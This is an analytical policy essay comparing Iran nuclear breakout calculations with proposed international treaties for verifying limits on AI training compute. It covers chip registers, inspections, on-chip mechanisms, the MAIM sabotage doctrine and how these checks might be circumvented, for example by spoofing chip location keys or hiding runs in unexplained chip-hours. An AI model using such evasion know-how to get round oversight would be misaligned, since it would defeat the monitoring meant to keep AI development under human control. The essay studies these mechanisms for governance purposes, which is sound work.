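Breakout time can be estimated by dividing the separative work needed for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium by the work the installed centrifuges do in a year. The Washington Institute estimates that a bomb's worth takes about 5,000 units of separative work when starting from natural uranium, and that an IR-1 centrifuge does 0.75 to 1 unit a year. At one unit a year each, 5,060 IR-1s would need just under twelve months.

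The formula also shows why Iran's breakout time was so much shorter before the deal, when it had about 9,000 centrifuges running and another 9,000 installed but idle. The stock figures in the first two rows come from the Washington Institute.

| Enrichment capacity | Starting from natural uranium | Using enriched stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s, early 2015 | 6–7 months | About 3 months, with several tonnes at 3.5% |
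| 18,000 IR-1s, if Iran had switched on the rest | About 3 months | 4–6 weeks, with the same stock |
| 5,060 IR-1s, under the deal | About 12 months | Somewhat less, because the stock is too small for one bomb |
| 16,600 units a year, in 2022 | Under 4 months | Days, with enough uranium at 60% |

The usual estimate of Iran's breakout time before the deal, two to three months, lies between the two results for 18,000 machines. It is based on Iran using everything it had, with some time allowed for the idle machines to start.

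The limit on the stockpile was as important as the limit on centrifuges, because uranium that is already enriched needs less further work to reach weapons grade. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, of which roughly 7.5 kilograms is uranium-235, less than a third of what one bomb needs. Iran would have had to separate most of the rest from natural uranium.

*Coming Up Short*, from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, reaches a similar result by a different method. It starts with 5,000 units of capacity and the 300 kilograms, and assumes that Iran installs more centrifuges of the same type each month. Iran then needs seven months to accumulate enough low-enriched uranium and a little under two more to raise it to weapons grade. Rearranging the plant brings the total closer to a year. The model is deliberately crude, but it shows that the simple division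 is roughly right for the deal's limits.

The answer is sensitive to *s*. A different Washington Institute analysis used a remark by Iran's nuclear chief to infer that an IR-1 might produce about 1.3 units a year, which would cut the breakout time from a year to seven or eight months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended the assumption of one unit because it fitted eight years of operation. Operating records are better evidence than a remark about nominal output, although a government in a hurry might run its machines harder than before. The one-year figure was a reasonable estimate, with an uncertainty of several months.

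Stocks enriched to 60% shorten the breakout time much more. At that level, about 1.7 kilograms of uranium contain a kilogram of uranium-235, so only about a hundredth of the original 5,000 units of enrichment work remains. By September 2022 Iran's plants could do about 16,600 units a year, according to an analysis published by The Cipher Brief (2022). At that capacity, making one bomb's worth from natural uranium would take under four months, but further enriching enough 60% material could in theory take only days. This is consistent with the US estimate of under a week in May 2025.

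A large stock of enriched uranium also shortens the time to later bombs. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes of June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Under the deal's limits, Iran would have needed roughly another year to produce enough material for each additional bomb, unless it installed more centrifuges.

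### Was a year long enough?

In the Washington Institute's fact sheet, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated that if Iran broke out openly at a declared plant, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks and its Board would act one or two weeks later. That would leave about eleven months of a one-year breakout time.

If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would depend on samples of dust and material, which laboratories would need at least two months to analyse. Confirming a suspicious result and hearing Iran's explanation would take at least another month. A one-year breakout would then leave perhaps eight or nine months. Heinonen, who thought the actual breakout time might be shorter, feared that only three or four months would remain. Iran could also cause further delay by disputing the meaning of the agreement.

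A year was therefore long enough to detect a breakout at declared plants, even with some delay. It was long enough to respond only if governments acted much faster than they had between 2002 and 2006. The negotiators tried to make a faster response possible with snapback, a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that neither Russia nor China could veto.

### Secret plants and missing steps

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* acknowledges that the one-year estimate covered only known plants, although US intelligence thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. JINSA (2026), an American security think tank, makes the broader criticism that US policy since 2015 has focused too narrowly on known enrichment sites.

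Defenders of the deal could point to its monitoring of the supply chain. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and the IAEA was supposed to track Iran's uranium from the ore-processing plants onwards and its centrifuges from the manufacture of their rotors. To avoid detection, Iran would have had to duplicate several industries in secret. The monitoring partly restored the danger signals of 1946, because an undeclared rotor workshop would have been a violation whatever the rotors were for.

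The same reasoning explains why the deal left Iran's surplus centrifuges in monitored storage. Some critics wanted Iran to destroy them. Brookings replied that Iran would then have asked for a factory to make replacements for machines that broke down, and its legitimate production would have made illicit production harder to spot. As long as Iran had old machines to use as spares, almost any production of new ones was suspicious.

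Supply-chain monitoring can reveal a new secret programme, but it is less effective against one that already has its materials. Heinonen pointed out before the deal that inspectors needed to establish how many centrifuges Iran had and where they were. Inspectors also need to monitor continuously. Iran began restricting their access in 2021 in response to the American withdrawal from the deal, so under a later agreement they would have to reconstruct an inventory for years in which they were not counting. In November 2026 the IAEA still had not inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

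Others object that breakout time exaggerates the danger because it leaves out the time needed to build a weapon, which the Arms Control Association estimates at several months or longer. The association also argues that no government would leave the NPT for one untested bomb, and that making several would take longer and give others more chances to notice. A nuclear test would very probably be detected.

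These are good reasons not to treat the breakout time as the date of an attack. They were strongest while the deal's limits held, because a second and third bomb would have needed much more enrichment. With enough 60% material for ten bombs, a state could have the uranium for a small arsenal almost as soon as it had enough for one bomb. Building the weapons would still take time, but other governments would have to respond without measurements of that work from inspectors.

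### Limits that expire

The most direct objection was that Iran could wait, because the limits on centrifuges were due to loosen in stages. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) describes these stages, drawing on Iran's long-term plan. After eight years, Iran could expand its manufacture of centrifuges and its work on the most advanced types. In years 11 to 13 it would install more efficient models, and after year 13 there was apparently no limit on the numbers of two of these models.

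While defending the framework agreement of April 2015, President Obama acknowledged that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*. The center argued that Iran might reach the edge of a weapons capability without breaking the agreement. Inspectors would then have no violation to detect until Iran made its final dash for a weapon, which would leave almost no time to respond.

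The Arms Control Association replied that the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's total enrichment capacity the same, so the breakout time would stay at a year or more for over a decade. The 300-kilogram limit would last for 15 years, and some of the monitoring for 20 or 25. Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. Supporters could also argue that a permanent limit was not on offer, and that having a year's warning for a decade was better than the two or three months' warning available without a deal.

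That reply is a convincing argument that the deal was better than no deal, but it does not solve the problem of the later years. Continued monitoring could have detected a breakout quickly but would not have slowed it down. After year 13, the deal would have protected other states only if Iran's intentions had changed by then or the parties had negotiated new limits.

Nobody found out which would have happened, because the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. By January 2024, when the first restrictions on manufacturing advanced centrifuges were due to loosen, Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for nearly three years.

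## Verified limits on AI development: what current treaty proposals contain

The Iran deal gained time by limiting centrifuges and enriched uranium, which inspectors could count. Most detailed proposals for an AI agreement would similarly limit the specialised chips that companies use to train AI systems. Companies and governments would keep their own data centres, much as states keep their own nuclear plants, and inspectors would check how the chips were being used.

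### Why the proposals count chips

Nobody can reliably measure how dangerous an AI system will be before it is trained, but inspectors can find and count the chips needed to train it. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that GPT-4 had taken 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and that another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would use tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, so a government could hardly hide the site.

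Few companies make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print their finest circuits. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item of dual-use equipment whose export the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59.

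A limit on these chips would also leave ordinary computers unaffected. Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100, a leading chip from the American company Nvidia, at $40,000. It argues that linking hundreds of cheaper chips to match one H100 makes little economic sense, because slow connections and limited memory waste much of their capacity.

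All of this assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge amounts of computation. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many separate sites.

### Four designs

Researchers have been drafting such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four later proposals differ considerably in design.

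The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles that would stop progress towards AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

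The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, released in July 2026, is a scenario meant to recommend a policy rather than predict the future. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries then approach superintelligence slowly and together.

Belfield proposes letting frontier development continue under supervision. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set standards and audit compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members would refuse to export advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.

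Finke takes a cap on training computation as given and focuses on how it should end. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some weaker states do not join.

| | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Belfield | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; approval needed from 10<sup>22</sup>; restrictions on research | Slower progress, with a pause at the level of human genius in the mid-2030s | No ban; notification, and perhaps later approval, above about 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Cap on training computation, at a level for the parties to set |
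| Inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Joint US-Chinese regime, with public research | National regulators, audited by the new agency | Left to other proposals |
| Answer to a violation | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Threat to destroy computing capacity | No advanced chips until the country complies | Mainly loss of reputation, perhaps sanctions |
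| End | No fixed term; 12 months' notice to withdraw | Superintelligence in 2040 | Standing regime with a rising threshold | Five years, with a possible two-year extension; four months' notice to withdraw |

### What the thresholds mean in practice

Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the amount of computation developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone can download many of these models, so no treaty could recall them. The draft instead bans further training of older models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

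Parties would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

| H100 chips | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
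|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

These figures are optimistic for large groups of chips, which lose some efficiency to coordination. Even so, a government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit the same day.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at a level they consider safe with the algorithms of 2025, to leave a margin for error, so passing it would not in itself give the violator a dangerous system. Nobody knows how much time that margin gives, because there is no agreed end point for an AI breakout.

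The proposal acknowledges the objection that leaving the chips in existence makes the breakout time too short. It estimates that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. It still favors monitoring, because this preserves the benefits of existing AI services, and it expresses optimism that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The Iran deal, by contrast, removed most of Iran's centrifuges and monitored the rest.

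### Restricting research or publishing it

A cap on computation does not stop progress, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable system falls to a third each year. They would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

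To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is a manageable number to watch, but they concede that a small group working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

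The AI Futures Project would publish all AI research so that every country can see what the others are doing. The drawback is that secret projects can read it too. According to a reply in the online discussion *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan lets computing capacity grow but heavily limits progress in algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The lawful projects would then have far more computing power than any hidden rival.

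That advantage has to be very large. The same discussion gives a median estimate that a secret project might have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the rate used above, that many chips working together would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 11 minutes. *Plan A* could perhaps work despite such a project if lawful projects were far enough ahead, but the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues could not.

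### Who decides that a country has cheated

Like the consultants of 1946, Scher and colleagues defined violations without reference to intent. Any unauthorised AI development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A large unregistered group of chips is a violation even if its owner uses it to forecast the weather, provided the chips could be used for AI.

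Under the proposed agreement, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's council orders an inspection of a suspected site, inspectors must get access within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal.

But the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, and the draft does not bar members from voting on their own cases. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The Iran deal avoided this by letting a majority of its commission overrule Iran. Under the draft, the finding and decision (*C* in the timing condition) would be very quick for most countries but could be delayed indefinitely for the United States and China, the two that matter most.

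Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting countries act alone. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learns. Any party with credible evidence could also take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, without a prior vote. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus. A country could thus respond quickly to a violation by a great power, but it would risk the war that Acheson warned about in 1946.

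Belfield's response to violations, cutting off access to new chips, is milder and easier to reverse. Chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so a country that can't get new ones falls behind the frontier. But it could still use the chips it already has for a quick breakout. Belfield thinks the new agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of the wider rivalry, Chinese objections to existing export controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could prevent allies from undercutting each other's safety rules, but it would not limit China, the main competitor.

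### How the limits would end

An agreement on AI has to cover what happens if it succeeds as well as if it fails, because its supporters usually want AI development to resume once it is safe. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Instead, they mainly described what happens when a country wants to leave.

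Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. This plan avoids defining "safe" at the start, when experts disagree, but a government that wanted the limits gone might only have to keep refusing to agree. Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed expiry date can spend the preceding years preparing for it.

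Scher and colleagues set no date for ending the restrictions, but suggest they might end after researchers have built a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible but leave much room for disagreement, and the United States and China would both have to accept that they had been met.

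The proposals also differ on how much notice a departing country must give. Among earlier treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

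The 12-month withdrawal period in the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to protect the countries that stay. During that year, the departing country would have to remove its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, so that it could not leave with the means for a breakout. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A great power is unlikely to leave peacefully on those terms, and Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building bombs despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but did not include them in the draft.

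*Plan A* has a practical time limit. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes it would take about ten years for someone to build computing capacity that others cannot track. A deal signed in 2029 would reach that point in about 2039, just before the planned arrival of superintelligence.

### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of large amounts of computing power follow the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres. The tasks need different methods because inspectors cannot learn about an undeclared data centre from the records of another, however complete those records are.

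*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews many of the same methods and estimates how soon they could be ready. The table combines the two studies with estimates from the draft agreement.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Chips that have gone missing or changed hands | Possible now for new chips; older ones must first be found |
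| Inspections of data centres | How many chips are present and whether any leave | Possible at once, given access |
| Functions built into chips | A chip's location and the work it has done | Two to five years to develop, plus time to replace or adapt chips |
| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic, power use or the contents of memory | Under two years to design and test one type; others have unsolved problems |
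| Repeating reported work | False reports about what the chips did | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Available with little preparation; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | In use now; hard for outsiders to check |

### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

A chip register works like nuclear accounting. The factory reports each chip's serial number, every owner reports its sale or transfer, and inspectors compare the entries with what they find in data centres. Belfield thinks a basic version could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers.

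The difficulty is accounting for the millions of chips that companies sold before any register existed. A treaty would have to trace them through sales records, electricity use, police investigations and intelligence. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that new production will soon make these chips irrelevant, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In *Plan A*, the audited sites would hold 98.5% of chips, but the remaining 1.5% could still be a large number.

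Inspectors can immediately start counting the chips at a declared data centre, installing cameras and seals, and checking that nothing leaves. Governments already accept similar arrangements in other industries. For example, two resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at every American commercial nuclear power plant. But neither chip counts nor cameras can show whether a chip is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

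A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that has moved too far from the server answers too late. Scher and Thiergart say the main weakness is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear somewhere else, so existing chips probably need better protection before governments could rely on this method.

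### Checking what the chips have done

One approach makes forbidden training runs technically difficult. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions with a finished one. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and only slow links to the outside. Such a group can still serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the cables but would not have to see any code. The method depends on current training techniques, which developers may change.

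Another approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator reports what each chip was doing, and inspectors repeat samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors treat those hours as explained. They then calculate whether the unexplained hours would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

How well this works depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can explain 95% of them. At the rate assumed by Scher and colleagues, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which exceeds their threshold. Inspectors would have to explain more than 96% of the chip-hours, and the unexplained hours would add up from month to month. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the data centre could not reach it in a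 month even if inspectors explained none of its work.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand H100s running for two months can perform about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times the limit in the draft treaty. Their system therefore suits a high threshold such as Belfield's better than the low one that Scher and colleagues propose.

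Devices attached to the chips could make the operator's reports harder to falsify. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, sensors would record power use, and inspectors would compare both with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart were most hopeful about a secure processor, fitted next to the chip, that could compare the chip's memory with the operator's report and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

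Functions inside the chip would give the clearest record of its work, according to Baker and colleagues, but they present the hardest security problems. Each government would have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden a weakness in the design. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop functions that can resist a state trying to cheat secretly. Replacing the world's chips with secure ones might then take four more years, though they think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years.

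Every method of inspecting activity inside a data centre creates a risk of theft. A company's model can be worth billions, and a government may be using the same building for intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford survey, lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties, along with proving that something is not happening. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted devices analyse the data confidentially and report only whether it matches the declaration. They also warn that verification could concentrate power, especially if one device can both monitor a chip and switch it off.

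### People, intelligence and the time needed to prepare

Verification methods that rely on people need much less new technology. Large AI projects employ many engineers, and any of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. The draft treaty would require members to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues regard these methods as the most readily available, but whether they work depends on how loyal the participants are and how well they can lie. Violations would be hardest to detect this way in a small project in a country that closely controls its citizens.

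Intelligence services can search for undeclared sites without the other country's permission. But governments may be unable to show their evidence without revealing how they got it. That makes intelligence more useful for deciding where to request an inspection than for persuading a sceptical council.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. But they say that governments could probably circumvent the methods on and around the chips until engineers make substantial progress, and that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

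In 2026 most of this work had yet to be done. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urged the United States to develop verification technology faster so that an agreement between rivals would be possible if one became necessary. The AI Futures Project allows one to two years for this work. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, wrote the day after the plan's release that its authors were still very uncertain about the best strategy.

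If governments wanted an agreement before the verification technology was ready, they would have to rely on inspectors inside the data centres. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about this approach, because greater access can often make up for missing technology. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. That rule would protect the agreement during the early years, but it could shut down commercial services that many people depend on.

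### Where the comparison with uranium holds

Like uranium, advanced chips are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count, and making them requires rare equipment. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a stockpile loses its value as better ones appear, whereas uranium-235 keeps for hundreds of millions of years. A country that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep buying or making new chips.

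Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that nuclear controls cannot work on AI because software is intangible. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of training, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The reply is sound for training, but it does not make the finished model controllable. Inspectors can recover or account for bomb-grade uranium after it leaves the plant because it is a physical substance, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy to another country while every chip stays at its registered location.

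Measurement is also harder. A sample of uranium dust can show how far someone enriched it, even long afterward. A chip looks the same after an illegal training run as before, so inspectors have to observe the training as it happens or keep reliable records of it. If monitoring lapses, they may be unable to reconstruct what they missed. The IAEA faced a similar problem with Iran's centrifuges after 2021, but it could still measure any uranium it found.

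AI inspectors would face political difficulties that nuclear inspectors largely avoided, because private companies own most large AI data centres and rent them to thousands of customers. The nuclear safeguards system developed alongside a small industry, and the IAEA still took until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding, to agree its standard model for comprehensive inspections. AI inspectors would enter an industry that is already large, and every restriction would affect businesses with no connection to frontier training.

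Existing models pose another problem with no good nuclear parallel. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. They said that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible to verify. Their assumption about existing models is already doubtful. Fist and colleagues describe current AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. An agreement made now would probably have to monitor use from the start.

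### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Neither government has adopted these designs as policy. In the conference version of their draft treaty, published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. His proposal emphasised coordinating rules and sharing the technology more widely rather than capping training. It also fits poorly with drafts that would give the United States and China sole control of the council.

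The United States has been more hostile to international institutions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This position is a serious obstacle to an International AI Agency, though it does not rule out a direct agreement with China. President Trump had also revoked the 2023 executive order that Belfield treated as one of the foundations for international rules. American policy towards Chinese AI has relied mainly on export controls, which Belfield expected to last because both Republicans and Democrats support them.

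The American public may favour limits on AI more than its government does. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans, including majorities in every party, said AI was developing too fast. The poll did not measure whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which both the draft treaty and any reciprocal inspection system would require.

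## Countermeasures instead of penalties: rearmament, sabotage and military strikes

Inspectors need permission to enter a site, and collective penalties need the support of several governments. Some strategists doubt that either will come in time. They think violators are restrained instead by what other states will do on their own, which may include building the forbidden weapon too, sabotaging the violator's programme or bombing it.

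Countermeasures are attractive because a state acting alone can respond quickly. It needs no vote, so the finding and decision (*C* in the timing condition) take only as long as one government needs to make up its mind. Potential violators who expect a quick response may decide not to cheat. But a government acting alone can also act on a mistaken suspicion, and nobody can overrule it.

### Rebuilding the weapons

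In the 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at The New Yorker, proposed that nuclear states dismantle their bombs and rely on their ability to make new ones. Ford (2009), in *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, traces the idea to a conversation Schell had in 1978 with William Shawn, the magazine's editor. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so a government that cheated would know that its rivals could soon build bombs too. The consultants of 1946 had counted on a similar reaction when they proposed a strategic balance of plants. Schell wanted to deter cheating this way without a world government or police force.

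The proposal depends on how fast states can rebuild. According to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books in October 1984, Schell hoped technical experts could confirm that about a month would be enough. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser for defence in Britain, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything. He also thought no nuclear power was willing to dismantle its weapons.

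If all states rebuild at the same speed, the violator's lead is again only *D* + *C*. If they do not, the difference adds to it:

*lead* = *D* + *C* + (*R* − *V*)

Here *V* is the time the violator needs to build a bomb and *R* is the time its rival needs. Suppose the rival takes a month to notice and two weeks to decide. If secret preparation lets the violator finish in two months while the rival needs four, the violator will be the only nuclear power for three and a half months.

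In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell argued that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm with nuclear weapons. He expected the great powers to jointly put moral, economic and perhaps military pressure on smaller violators, and they would no longer be defending their own privilege of having nuclear weapons.

Christopher Ford reached the same idea independently in 2007, when he was the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation. He had watched the IAEA Board take years to refer Iran to the Security Council, and he doubted that such slow institutions could deter anyone from breaking an abolition treaty. American officials were already dismantling reserve warheads faster because they expected to have factories that could quickly make new ones. Ford asked whether the same reasoning could justify dismantling even the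 last warhead, and the Bush administration began to advocate the idea publicly that spring. His version relied on keeping equipment, materials and trained staff ready for production, not on knowledge alone.

### Why a rebuilding race could be worse than the arsenals it replaced

The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of modern deterrence theory, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than one with some. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) predicted that a dozen or more countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons on high alert, along with lists of each other's nuclear plants to attack. In a crisis, each would assume that the others had already started rebuilding. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' plants, or threaten to do so unless they let its saboteurs in. Schelling worried most about a major war, because no nuclear weapons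 existed when the Second World War began in 1939, and governments invented and used them before it ended.

Differences in rebuilding speed make this worse. As the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons* explains, a state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start sooner in any crisis. In the example above, the slower state would have to start two months early to finish at the same time as its rival, so it would break the treaty first. A state that is ahead has a reason to attack before its rival catches up.

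The capability is also hard to preserve. The United States lost its ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989, and it did not finish certifying a newly made pit until June 2007. It was in no hurry for much of that time, but it still had thousands of warheads and a large weapons establishment, which a disarmed country would not. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, expects democracies to find it harder than dictatorships to keep paying for factories and specialists that they hope never to use. A few consolidated plants would be cheaper to maintain, but an attacker could then stop the whole effort by destroying one.

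The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to Schelling that countries would not have disarmed unless relations between the United States and Russia had improved. It added that a government would weigh the costs before rearming, so the urge to strike first could be resisted. That is plausible for an ordinary crisis, but it assumes that good relations will last, and states need a deterrent mainly in case they do not. Ford likewise writes that the conditions that would make this kind of disarmament safe might also remove most of the need for the deterrent.

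Agreed procedures for rearming might let a country respond openly to a violation without looking like a second violator. Research by Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) called for clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. Schelling suggested, without much confidence, a "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small arsenals and let the existing inspectors watch.

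### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

If the first state to build superintelligence could prevent everyone else from catching up, it would be too late for rivals to respond by building their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI before it succeeded.

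Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would want to stop it. According to the paper, they could do so for now because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

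*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, describes an escalation from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds corrupting a rival's models, and suggests that the threat of sabotage alone might persuade countries to avoid provocative work. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. These precedents are mixed evidence, because North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

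The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, states would instead sabotage a rival's AI project before it causes harm. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state therefore doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of losing the project is what deters it. The scheme needs no treaty in its minimal form, but they consider it more stable if governments also agree on thresholds, explain in advance how they would escalate, and let each other verify how their data centres are used.

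### Objections to the AI proposal

Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

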